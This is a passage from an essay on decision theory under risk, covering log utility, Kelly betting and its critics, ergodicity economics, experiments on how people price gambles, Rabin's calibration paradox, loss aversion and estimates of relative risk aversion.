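for all wealth levels w and y and every positive λ. Taking the derivative with respect to y gives λ·u'(λy) = u'(y), and setting y = 1 gives u'(λ) = u'(1)/λ. The slope of u is therefore inversely proportional to wealth, which was Bernoulli's hypothesis, and u is the logarithm up to its scale and origin.

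Log utility is convenient because an agent can judge a bet from its percentage gains and losses alone, and the total utility gain over several rounds is the sum of the utility gains in each round.

No agent needs utility differences to stay the same when wealth and payoffs are scaled together, because the size of a utility difference means nothing by itself. Such scaling leaves the agent's choices unchanged under any utility function with constant relative risk aversion, including −1/w. An agent's choices don't even need to be independent of scale. Someone who needs 50 to live on may reasonably refuse a gamble that could take them from 60 to 40, but accept the same gamble at ten times the scale, where losing would leave them with 400.

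Lewandowski interprets log utility as a kind of risk neutrality. A risk-neutral agent accepts a gamble if it adds money on average, while a log-utility agent accepts if the geometric mean return is positive. One can add risk aversion to either rule by applying exponential utility to the quantity that the agent averages. Applying exponential utility with constant β to the logarithm of the return gives a relative risk aversion of 1 + β.

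For example, a log-utility agent is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. For an agent with u(w) = −1/w, whose β is 1, the same gamble is as bad as losing 20% of their wealth for certain. This agent also evaluates gambles by percentage changes in wealth, but dislikes uncertainty about those percentages.

### Kelly's growth rate

The better-known argument for the logarithm concerns repeated bets. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable communication channel. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

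Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, derives the growth rate for a simpler case, an even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose the bettor starts with V₀ and always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on heads. After n tosses, with H heads and T tails, wealth is

Vₙ = V₀ · (1 + f)^H · (1 − f)^T.

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the average growth rate per toss:

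(1/n)·ln(Vₙ/V₀) = (H/n)·ln(1 + f) + (T/n)·ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, H/n approaches 0.6 and T/n approaches 0.4 with probability 1, so the growth rate approaches

g = 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in log wealth from one toss, so the stake that maximizes expected log wealth after one toss also maximizes the long-run growth rate. The slope of g is zero when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f is 20%, and wealth grows by about 2% a toss. The derivation works for any independently repeated bet whose gains and losses are shares of current wealth.

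For an even chance of gaining 105 or losing 100, assume that the gamble shrinks and grows with the agent's wealth. An agent who takes it at full size at wealth W, and in proportion at other levels, has a growth rate of

½·ln(1 + 105/W) + ½·ln(1 − 100/W).

The next table follows agents who start with 100 and play 1,000 rounds.

| Wealth for the full-size gamble | Change after a win | Change after a loss | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
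|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,400 | +1.25% | −1.19% | 125 | 135 |
| 4,200 | +2.50% | −2.38% | 135 | 181 |
| 2,100 | +5.00% | −4.76% | 100 | 329 |
| 1,050 | +10.00% | −9.52% | 9 | 1,078 |

An agent with wealth of 4,200 maximizes growth by taking the whole gamble. At 2,100, the critical wealth, taking the whole gamble produces zero growth. Under log utility, an agent with 3,000 who must take all of the gamble or none should accept, but would prefer to take about 71% of it. At 1,050, average wealth grows more than tenfold, while the median bettor loses over 90%.

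Ziemba (2013), in *Response to Paul A Samuelson letters and papers*, lists theorems that Leo Breiman proved in 1961 about the Kelly strategy. With probability 1, its wealth eventually exceeds that of any essentially different strategy by an ever larger factor. It also minimizes the expected time to reach a wealth target, in the limit as the target grows.

But the long run can be very long. Even at the best bet size, an agent who takes the +105/−100 gamble needs about 18,000 rounds, or about 50 years at one round a day, for a 95% chance of being ahead. According to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, such waits are typical of risky business ventures, but the Kelly strategy can take the lead fairly soon if risk is low.

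Ziemba also reports a simulation of 700 independent bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Of 1,000 simulated bettors who used the Kelly stake, 166 multiplied their wealth more than a hundredfold, but 13% did not come out ahead, and the unluckiest lost 98% of their wealth. At half that stake, about 95% came out ahead, but only one gained a hundredfold.

### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) argued that many people had wrongly concluded from such results that maximizing the geometric mean at each stage will maximize, or nearly maximize, expected utility at the end of a long sequence.

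The 60% coin is a counterexample to that belief. An agent with constant relative risk aversion should stake the same fraction in every independent round, however many rounds remain. That fraction is 38.5% under square-root utility, 20% under log utility and 10.1% under −1/w. Here are the certainty equivalents of 100 rounds for agents who start with 100.

| Stake each round | Under √w | Under ln w | Under −1/w |
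|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 581 | 455 | 276 |
| 20% | 1,979 | 749 | 100 |
| 38.5% | 5,050 | 111 | 0.03 |

Each agent prefers their own stake by a wide margin, which grows with the number of rounds. For the agent in the last column, the Kelly stake of 20% is exactly as good as not playing, however many rounds there are, because each round multiplies the average of 1/wealth by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.

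The middle column is also the median final wealth, and by that measure the Kelly bettor is far ahead. The Kelly bettor has an 82% chance of ending richer than the square-root bettor after 100 rounds, and about a 99.9% chance after 1,000. But when the square-root bettor wins, the margin is large. If 70 of the 100 tosses land heads, the square-root bettor has about 369,000 and the Kelly bettor has about 43,000. Square-root utility rises fast enough with wealth that these lucky runs give the square-root bettor the higher expected utility.

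In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 paper, Samuelson conceded that a bettor who maximizes expected log wealth would almost surely end up ahead of him in the long run. He still preferred to follow "my own tastes for risk".

Some bettors try to allow for their tastes by dividing the Kelly stake by their relative risk aversion. *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin* (Whelan, 2023) shows that this is generally a poor approximation. For an agent with a relative risk aversion of 2, it works well on the 60% coin, where it gives a stake of 10% instead of the optimal 10.1%. But if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the Kelly stake is 80%, and the same agent should stake 50%, not 40%.

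Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, accepts that it maximizes expected utility only for an agent with log utility. He also quotes a distinction by Harry Markowitz, which suggests that the disagreement is about what utility depends on. If it depends on final wealth and isn't logarithmic, the Kelly strategy doesn't get closer to optimal as the game gets longer. If it depends on the growth rate achieved, the Kelly strategy is optimal in the limit of a long game.

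The growth argument therefore combines a theorem with a claim about preferences. The theorem describes what repeated betting does to wealth, and it holds for every bettor, whatever they want. The claim is that the agent should value money in a way that makes the long-run growth rate decisive. The price of the ticket depends on this claim, which the theorem does not support. Foster and Hart's no-bankruptcy theorem has the same limitation, since it only matters to an agent who wants a guarantee against bankruptcy.

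### Is Kelly betting about utility?

Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. As Lynn quotes him, this reason "has nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money. Kelly contrasted this gambler with a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That man's gains add up instead of compounding, so over many weeks he does best by choosing the bet with the highest average profit.

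On the forum LessWrong, a user called SimonM wrote that Kelly betting is about repeated bets and not just log utility. Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that almost every argument for Kelly betting either fails or assumes log utility. Repetition alone changes nothing for someone with linear utility. To maximize average wealth after two independent rounds, they should maximize it in each round, which means staking everything on the 60% coin every time. Demski argues that if this seems mad, the problem is the linear utility function, and that the problem already exists in the first round.

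Future bets can change what money is worth now, but they don't bring every sensible utility function close to a logarithm. Demski's example is a traveller who needs $5 for the bus and can make one double-or-nothing bet at even odds. Because of the bet, having $2.50 is worth half as much as having the fare, instead of nothing. Demski had believed that a long series of bets would make any sensible utility function nearly logarithmic, until SimonM pointed to a result by the economist Jan Mossin. Under constant relative risk aversion, independent future rounds don't change the agent's attitude to the current bet, so the square-root agent doesn't become more like a logarithmic one.

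Another defense of Kelly betting is that it maximizes median wealth, or wealth at any other fixed percentile, in the long run. Demski objects that maximizing a fixed percentile is a bad general rule for handling risk. Someone who maximizes the median doesn't care how terrible the worst 49% of outcomes are.

Demski thinks only one argument for Kelly betting doesn't rely on log utility, which is that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time. This could appeal to someone who mainly wants to be richer than their rivals, but it is false for short games. In a single toss of the 60% coin, a rival who stakes 21% beats the Kelly bettor whenever the coin lands heads, which happens 60% of the time.

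Demski still recommends Kelly betting as a rule of thumb, reasoning that because Kelly's stakes look sensible and staking everything looks reckless, our preferences must be closer to log utility than to linear utility. The inference is fair, but it rules out very little, because a stake of 10% on the 60% coin also looks sensible and would suit an agent with a relative risk aversion of 2.

### Growth without a utility function

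Ole Peters and his collaborators try to remove the utility function, in a programme they call ergodicity economics. Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average for one person over a long time. Peters and his collaborators propose that a rational agent maximizes the growth of wealth over time, and that the right measure of growth depends on how gambles repeat.

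Their example is a coin toss that turns $1 into $1.50 or $0.60. Under additive repetition, each round adds 50 cents or subtracts 40 cents, however much the player has. Over many rounds, the player gains an average of 5 cents per round, which is also the expected gain, so the player should choose as if utility were linear. Under multiplicative repetition, each round adds 50% or subtracts 40%. Average wealth across players grows by 5% per round, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. Here the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, so the player should choose as if utility were logarithmic.

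Peters and Adamou's *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) extends this matching of utility functions to other patterns of repetition. An agent's apparent taste for risk would then be a fact about their circumstances. If the same 100-or-nothing ticket is offered repeatedly, a buyer with enough money to survive a run of losses should pay up to 50 each time. If the prize always equals the buyer's current wealth, a buyer with 100 should pay up to 38.20.

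This leaves open what to pay for a ticket offered only once. Peters and Gell-Mann admit that their method gives little insight into such gambles, but they think truly isolated gambles hardly exist, because every loss limits what one can do later. They also think multiplicative repetition is usually the more realistic model, which is plausible for an investment fund but less clear for a person whose wages and rent don't scale with their savings. Demski calls the method ad hoc because someone has to decide which quantity to average and how to turn a single decision into an endless game.

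Peters also argues that expected-utility theory wrongly assumes that averages over possible outcomes show what happens over time. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that the theory makes no assumption about time. They are right, since the axioms justify averaging utilities even for a choice made only once.

Doctor and his co-authors also test the growth rate as a criterion. Suppose someone with $10,000 must choose between two three-round processes. In the first, every round divides wealth by 1,000, which leaves less than a cent after all three. In the second, each round has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing wealth by 10^200,000 and otherwise multiplies it by 10. The second process leaves $10 million more than 99.9% of the time, yet the first has the higher expected growth rate. The example is an equally strong objection to log utility, which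 ranks the processes the same way. But it depends on a sum of money far too small to exist, so it matters little for actual tickets.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as the old growth strategy with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that a general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, take the critique to mean that their model works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They answer that uncertainty is large in the cases where they use the model.

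That answer makes a theory of risk more necessary, because the growth rate becomes certain only after infinitely many rounds. After 100 tosses of the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor could have 749 or 43,000, and the growth rate alone doesn't determine how much that uncertainty should bother an agent.

### Experiments with two kinds of repetition

Ergodicity economics makes a testable prediction that people should be more cautious with gambles that multiply their wealth than with gambles that add to it. An experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey tested only the first kind. As Lynn describes it, they gave 61 financially trained people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time, with winnings capped at $250. Only 21% reached the cap, and 28% went bust, which can't happen to anyone who always stakes 20% of their balance. The average stake was about 15%, close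 to the Kelly stake of 20%, but stakes varied widely.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) compared the two situations. Eighteen people lay in a brain scanner on two days, starting each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). They first learned how each of nine images changed their wealth, by a fixed sum on one day and by a fixed factor on the other. They then made 312 choices a day between two pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had a 50% chance of being the one that counted. The experimenters hid the results and applied ten random ones at the end of the day.

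The researchers estimated each person's relative risk aversion on each day. It was higher on the multiplicative day for everyone, by 1.001 on average. The most likely values were about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, compared with the theory's predictions of 0 and 1.

A simpler check used only the 25 choices a day for which linear and log utility favour different options. Participants took the option that log utility favours 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% on the additive day. The shift between days is clear without any fitted model, but on the additive day participants showed no preference for the option that linear utility favours.

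Doctor and his co-authors criticized an early version of the study. The participants received only the final sum, but the analysis treated every choice as if its outcome were paid immediately. The effect of a choice on the final sum was also harder to work out on the multiplicative day, and people tend to avoid gambles whose probabilities they don't know. This could have made participants more cautious that day without any change in utility.

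In a second experiment, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found that only people who had to decide quickly were more cautious under multiplicative repetition.

In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the first experiment with a design that answers several of the criticisms. The team, which includes Peters, registered its analysis in advance. Participants could see their wealth throughout, every choice changed it immediately, and their bonus was proportional to their final wealth. The analysis covered 58 people, who each made 160 choices per session. Estimated relative risk aversion for the group was 0.10 in the additive session and 1.06 in the multiplicative one, and the estimate was higher in the multiplicative session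 for all 58. People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be so in the other (correlation 0.44), so individual tastes didn't disappear.

The rival model in this comparison was a form of expected-utility theory in which each person has the same relative risk aversion over game points in both sessions. An agent with log utility over their total wealth should instead be almost risk-neutral in both sessions, because the average bonus was only 500 kroner, about $75. The experiment therefore also counts against log utility of wealth as an account of people's choices, and it gives no evidence that people have log utility for their own money.

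It also doesn't show that the participants were trying to make their wealth grow. Suppose someone learns only the order of the nine images, from worst to best, and picks the pair with the higher average rank. In the multiplicative session, they would prefer the fifth and sixth images, which multiply wealth by 1.006 and 1.184, to the worst and best, which multiply it by 0.427 and 2.164. This choice matches log utility but not linear utility. In the additive session, they would again prefer the fifth and sixth images, which bring −49 and +108.5, to the worst and best, which bring −407 and +440.5, but here the choice matches linear utility.

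Choosing the pair with the higher average rank produces choices similar to those predicted by both utility functions, because the images' effects were spaced roughly evenly, in points in one session and in percentages in the other. Meder and colleagues spaced theirs in the same way. Skjold and colleagues ruled out some simple habits, such as repeating a choice after a win, but not this rule. Unevenly spaced effects would distinguish the rule from the utility functions, because the pair with the higher average rank would then often have the lower growth rate.

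## Do people price gambles this way?

Simply asking people for their prices is an unreliable test, because people who expect to haggle will overstate their price when selling and understate it when buying. Experimenters therefore need a procedure in which a false answer can only hurt the person who gives it.

### How experimenters elicit a price

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published the standard procedure in 1964. For the owner of a ticket, it works like this:

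1. The owner states the lowest price they would accept.
2. The experimenter draws an offer at random from a known range.
3. If the offer is at least the stated price, the owner sells the ticket and receives the offer.
4. If the offer is lower, the owner keeps the ticket and takes whatever it pays.

A buyer states the highest price they would pay, and buys at the randomly drawn price if it is no higher than that.

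The stated price affects whether a trade happens but not the price of the trade. The owner with log utility, 100 in other wealth and the ticket that pays 100 or nothing has a selling price of 41.42. If they state 50 and the offer is 45, they miss a sale they wanted. If they state 30 and the offer is 35, they have to sell for less than the ticket is worth to them. A false statement makes no difference for offers outside the gap between the stated price and the true one, so the owner should state the true price.

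This argument treats each offer separately, but the owner states one price before knowing the offer. The owner is therefore choosing between larger gambles, each a mixture of possible sales and the ticket itself. If the owner satisfies the independence axiom, improving the result for one offer improves the whole mixture, but otherwise it may not. Karni and Safra (1987) proved in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* that the design used in many such experiments elicits certainty equivalents if and only if the person maximizes expected utility.

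The error can be large. An agent with log utility and 100 in other wealth, who weights probabilities by the rank-dependent rule with h(p) = √p, should sell the ticket for any sure sum above 22.51. But if the offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the agent does best by stating about 30, and if offers only go up to 50, by stating about 35. The agent's tastes are the same in each case, but the random offer changes the whole gamble and therefore the weight of every outcome.

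Many experiments now use a list instead, in which each row is a choice between keeping the ticket and selling it for a set amount (1, 2, 3 and so on). The price is the amount at which the person switches from keeping to selling. If the experimenter then picks one row at random and carries out the person's choice, this is the same procedure in small steps, with the same weakness. The weakness disappears if people treat each row as a separate decision, as they may well do.

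### Owners ask for more than buyers pay

Selling prices in experiments are usually well above buying prices. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell surveyed many studies in 2002 and, as Lewandowski reports, found that the average ratio of selling price to buying price was 2.10 for lotteries and over 7 for goods that people don't normally trade in markets.

Under log utility, the selling price of the 100-or-nothing ticket is 2.10 times the buying price only at a wealth of about 15. At a wealth of 10,000, the selling price should exceed the buying price by about 0.001%. The participants in these experiments presumably had more than 15, so log utility of total wealth can't explain the gap.

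Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, measured the same people's buying and selling prices in four surveys of 4,000 American adults, chosen to represent the population. One ticket had an equal chance of paying 10,000 points, worth about $10, or nothing. Sellers started with the ticket, and buyers started with 10,000 points and could spend some of them on it. Each person priced two tickets in both roles, with the roles at opposite ends of a survey that took most people about 40 minutes.

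On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. Of the participants, 58% asked for more than they offered, 12% gave the same price for both, and 30% asked for less. The ratio of selling price to buying price averaged 2.07 across participants, close to the 2.10 from older studies, but the median was only 1.18. A few people with very low buying prices can raise the average ratio a great deal, so 2.10 probably overstates the typical gap in the older studies too.

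The next table rescales the prize to 100 and compares these averages with the prices under log utility.

| | Selling price | Buying price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, wealth 15 | 26.53 | 12.80 | 2.07 |
| Log utility, wealth 62 | 38.22 | 32.35 | 1.18 |
| Log utility, wealth 10,000 | 49.88 | 49.88 | 1.00 |
| Average in the surveys | 45 | 34 | 1.32 |

Log utility can match the ratio of the two prices if wealth is low enough, but then both prices are too low. The average selling price of 45 fits a wealth of about 200, and the average buying price of 34 fits about 70. A mixture of rich and poor participants wouldn't explain both averages either. Under log utility, the buying price's shortfall from 50 is at most 1.62 times the selling price's shortfall at the same wealth. Here the shortfalls are 16 and 5, a ratio of 3.2. The buyers had also just received an extra $10, which should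 have narrowed the gap.

The survey results conflict with any explanation based on wealth in a second way. Richer people should ask for more and offer more, so the two prices should be positively correlated across participants. Differences in risk aversion should have the same effect. But Chapman and colleagues found that the two prices were either uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated. Careless answers don't explain this, because people who gave a high selling price for one ticket also tended to do so for the other, and the same was true of buying prices. An earlier version of the work, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, puts the correlation in published experiments with students at around 0.15 to 0.2, still far below what expected utility implies.

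The surveys also measured risk aversion in other ways, and the measures fell into two groups. People's selling prices correlated with the sure sums they considered as good as a given gamble, while their buying prices correlated with the gambles they considered as good as a given sum. The two groups were only weakly correlated with each other, although under expected utility both depend on the same utility curve. So an experimenter who estimates someone's risk aversion from one kind of question may learn very little about how they will answer the other.

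### Choosing one ticket and asking more for the other

In a preference reversal, a person picks one ticket over another but demands a higher price for the one they turned down. Typically, one ticket is safer with a modest prize and the other is riskier with a larger prize, such as Lewandowski's pair of a 3/4 chance of 40 and a 1/2 chance of 100. Someone might choose the safer ticket, but ask 25 to sell it and 40 to sell the riskier one.

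Psychologists discovered preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted when people played for real money.

Occasional mistakes would also produce some reversals. Lewandowski notes that to rule out this explanation, an experimenter must show that people choose the safer ticket and price the riskier one higher more often than they do the opposite. Experiments commonly find this.

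No expected-utility agent does this, whatever their wealth, because selling prices, unlike buying prices, always rank tickets in order of preference. One possible explanation for the experimental results is that people's preferences are cyclic, so that they prefer the safer ticket to the riskier one, the riskier one to 30 in cash, and 30 in cash to the safer one. But Karni and Safra showed that an agent with rank-dependent utility can have transitive preferences and still state prices in the wrong order, because the stated prices aren't that agent's certainty equivalents.

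If that is what happens, a dealer who tried to exploit the stated prices might make no profit. The rank-dependent agent who stated 30 for the 100-or-nothing ticket would refuse to pay 30 to stop it from being sold for certain at 25. Another, psychological explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose. On either explanation, the price someone names in an experiment is a poor guide to what they would choose.

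### Rabin's calibration argument

Many people refuse an even chance of gaining 105 or losing 100. In 2000 Matthew Rabin showed what follows if an expected-utility agent with concave utility refuses this gamble at every level of wealth.

An agent who refuses the gamble would gain no more utility from another 105 than they would lose by giving up 100. The last 100 of the agent's wealth provides at most 100/105 of the utility of the last 105, because the other 5 lies lower down, where the utility curve is steeper. So if we divide wealth into blocks of 105, each block adds at most 20/21 as much utility as the one below it.

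A drop of less than 5% sounds harmless, but it compounds. After 95 blocks, or about 10,000, a further block adds less than 1% of what the first one did. Let A be the utility of the next block above the agent's current wealth. Then all the wealth in the world above that point adds at most

A·(1 + 20/21 + (20/21)² + …) = 21A.

Below the current wealth the blocks get more valuable, by a factor of at least 21/20 each time. Losing 15 of them, or 1,575, costs at least

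A·(21/20 + (21/20)² + … + (21/20)¹⁵) ≈ 22.7A.

The agent must therefore refuse a 50-50 bet that could lose 1,575, even if winning pays a trillion. Hardly anyone with a decent income would refuse such a bet.

The argument works even if the agent refuses the small gamble only over a limited range of wealth. In an example from Rabin that Lewandowski quotes, an agent who refuses an even chance of gaining 105 or losing 100 at any wealth up to 350,000 must also refuse an even chance of gaining 635,000 or losing 4,000 at a wealth of 340,000.

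A log-utility agent avoids this problem by accepting the small gamble. The critical wealth is 2,100 for +105/−100 and 635,000 · 4,000/631,000 ≈ 4,025 for +635,000/−4,000 (Lewandowski prints 4,035). At a wealth of 340,000, the agent should accept both gambles, and it values the small one at 2.48, slightly less than its average gain of 2.50.

So log utility is a sensible guide to the large gamble but makes the wrong prediction about the small one. Changing the curvature of the utility function doesn't fix that prediction. To refuse +105/−100, an agent with constant relative risk aversion would need a coefficient of about 24 at a wealth of 50,000 and about 162 at 340,000.

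### Which wealth counts?

The calculation above assumes that utility depends on everything the agent owns. Bernoulli also counted earning power as wealth. His definition works well for judging how bad bankruptcy would be, but it makes refusals of small gambles more puzzling. A graduate with an empty bank account and future earnings worth 500,000 should value a +105/−100 gamble at 2.49. But the graduate may be unable to borrow against those earnings, in which case a loss of 100 comes out of this month's food and rent.

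Some economists therefore keep expected utility and use a smaller W. Ariel Rubinstein argued that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't require the prizes to be levels of final wealth. Treating them that way is a further assumption, and on this view Rabin's argument refutes only that assumption.

Foster and Hart suggested informally that W could be gambling wealth, the money a person sets aside for gambles, and Lewandowski developed the idea. People who divide their money into budgets for housing, daily spending and gambling would consider only their gambling budget when offered a bet. With log utility and gambling wealth below 2,100, they would refuse +105/−100. They would also refuse +635,000/−4,000, which is sensible because their gambling budget can't cover a loss of 4,000.

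The hypothesis also predicts that selling and buying prices will move closer together if an experimenter gives people more money for gambling or shrinks the prizes. For someone with gambling wealth of 15, the ratio of selling price to buying price is 2.07 for a prize of 100 but only 1.04 for a prize of 10. Lewandowski proposes experiments of this kind.

But nobody knows how large a given person's gambling wealth is. Lewandowski concedes that leaving wealth as a free parameter removes much of the model's predictive power, and has no theory of how people set the budget. One could infer the budget from a person's prices, but could not then use the same prices to test the theory. The surveys by Chapman and colleagues also count against the idea, since people with larger gambling budgets should have had higher prices in both roles. And even if a self-imposed budget explains why someone with savings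 of 340,000 turns down +635,000/−4,000, refusing is still an expensive mistake.

In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's model, a far-sighted self controls an impulsive one by limiting how much cash it carries on a night out. The person judges a small gamble against that cash, because they would spend any winnings that night, but a much larger gamble makes them consider their total wealth. With log utility, they refuse +105/−100 if their pocket cash is below 2,100 and accept +635,000/−4,000 if their total wealth is above 4,025, and many people meet both conditions.

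Lewandowski reports that Fudenberg and Levine estimated pocket cash at roughly $20 to $100. For a ticket that pays $100 or nothing, log utility then gives a ratio of selling to buying price between 1.80 (at $20) and 1.08 (at $100), which is the right order of magnitude. Unlike gambling wealth, pocket cash comes with a theory that determines its size. But the model is more complicated, because the same person uses two different levels of wealth and must switch between them at some point. The pocket-cash explanation also fits someone at a nightclub better than someone taking an online survey that credits points to an account.

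Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano instead doubted the premise. They calculated how much absolute risk aversion a person needs to refuse a gamble across a range of wealth. For +105/−100, an exponential-utility agent refuses at every wealth if the coefficient is at least about 0.000476. At a wealth of 350,000, that coefficient means a relative risk aversion of about 167, far above anything the evidence supports. They concluded that people don't refuse such gambles over so wide a range. This reply keeps the theory intact and predicts that people with substantial wealth will accept such gambles.

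There is evidence against that prediction. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, credit James Cox and co-authors with the first experimental evidence for the pattern of refusals that Rabin assumed. They also argue that if most people refuse the gamble, including those who are somewhat richer than you, then you would probably refuse it too if you were that much richer. This argument is persuasive for modest differences in wealth, but weaker for the jump from a student to someone with 350,000, the sort of range that the most dramatic versions of Rabin's argument need.

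### Loss aversion

Rabin's explanation was loss aversion, the idea that people judge a gamble by its gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and give a loss more weight than an equal gain. If losses count double and utility is otherwise a straight line, +105/−100 is worth 105 − 200, so people refuse it. They accept +635,000/−4,000 because 635,000 is far more than the doubled loss of 8,000. The reference point moves with wealth, so people can make the same choices at any wealth without the utility curve flattening.

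Bleichrodt and colleagues designed an experiment to test this explanation against others, starting from an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10. A log-utility agent should refuse that gamble only if their wealth is below €110. The experiment presents the same final amounts in two ways. For example, one can give someone €50 and then offer the gamble, or offer them a choice between a certain €50 and an even chance of €61 or €40. If only final wealth matters, the two offers are identical. If people refuse because of the loss, they should be much more willing to gamble in the second version, where every outcome looks like a gain.

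The experiment also tested whether people refuse because they give the worse outcome too much weight, as in rank-dependent utility. For each participant, the researchers measured the probability of winning that carried exactly half the weight, such as 63%, and then offered the €11 prize with that probability. If weighting were the cause, this correction should remove the reluctance. They concluded that loss aversion alone caused the refusals, with no contribution from probability weighting or the curvature of utility.

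Loss aversion can also explain why owners ask for more than buyers pay. Suppose again that losses count double. A buyer who pays B for the 100-or-nothing ticket gains 100 − B or loses B, so the highest acceptable price solves 100 − B = 2B, which gives 33.33. An owner who sells for S gains S if the ticket loses and gives up 100 − S if it wins, so the lowest acceptable price solves S = 2(100 − S), which gives 66.67. A version of the theory by Ulrich Schmidt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden uses this calculation. A version by Botond Kőszegi and Rabin can give the same buying price but a selling price of 50.

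A factor of two is in line with other evidence. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) cites a meta-analysis that found an average of about 2. The prices of 50 and 33.33 are also fairly close to the survey averages of 45 and 34, but log utility fits about as well at a wealth of 70, where it gives prices of 39.09 and 33.98.

But the theory also predicts that more loss-averse people will have wider gaps. Chapman and colleagues tested this with three measures of loss aversion and found little sign of it, even after allowing for measurement error. About half of their participants weren't loss-averse. Earlier experiments with students had found a positive relationship, and the survey participants who scored highest on a reasoning test showed a hint of one, so the unusual abilities of student samples may partly explain the different results.

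Chapman and colleagues think the results fit better with theories in which the gap and loss aversion have separate causes. In one of these theories, people are cautious and unsure what a ticket is worth to them. Someone who thinks the 100-or-nothing ticket could be worth anything from 34 to 45 won't sell for less than 45 or buy for more than 34. An agent with incomplete preferences may have a similar range of prices.

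Loss aversion therefore explains Rabin's gambles well but the two prices less well. It also has a drawback as advice. Someone whose choices depend on the reference point will accept or refuse the same final outcomes according to how they are described, and no level of wealth or shape of the utility curve makes those choices consistent.

### Estimates of relative risk aversion

For larger risks, economists have estimated relative risk aversion from how households spend and invest. The idea is that assets that do badly when people are cutting their spending have to offer a higher average return, and how much higher depends on how risk-averse people are.

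Elminejad and colleagues collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies, and published the final version as *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025). In the 2022 version, the raw median is 1.26 for studies in economics journals and 17.82 for those in finance journals, which tend to focus on asset prices. Imprecise studies are more likely to be published if their estimates are large, and correcting for this bias divides the average by about seven. The corrected average is about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the method of correction.

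The economics figure matches log utility exactly, but Elminejad and colleagues warn against taking it as support for log utility. In standard models of saving, log utility also fixes how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. The measure of this should then also be 1, but an earlier meta-analysis put it at about 1/3. The warning matters more for modeling a lifetime of saving than for pricing a ticket that pays out at once, because the ticket's price depends only on risk aversion.

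An average of 1 also doesn't mean that most people are close to 1. The estimates mostly describe whole economies or groups of households, and studies of shareholders find lower values.

The difference between estimates of 1 and 7 matters when a risk is large relative to wealth. An owner with 100 in other wealth should ask 41.42 for the 100-or-nothing ticket if their relative risk aversion is 1, but only 11.96 if it is 7. For an owner with 10,000, the two prices are 49.88 and 49.13. So even at the highest corrected estimate, a person with ordinary savings should price a $10 ticket within a cent of its $5 average. But people in the surveys asked for about 50 cents less than the average when selling and offered about $1.60 less when buying.
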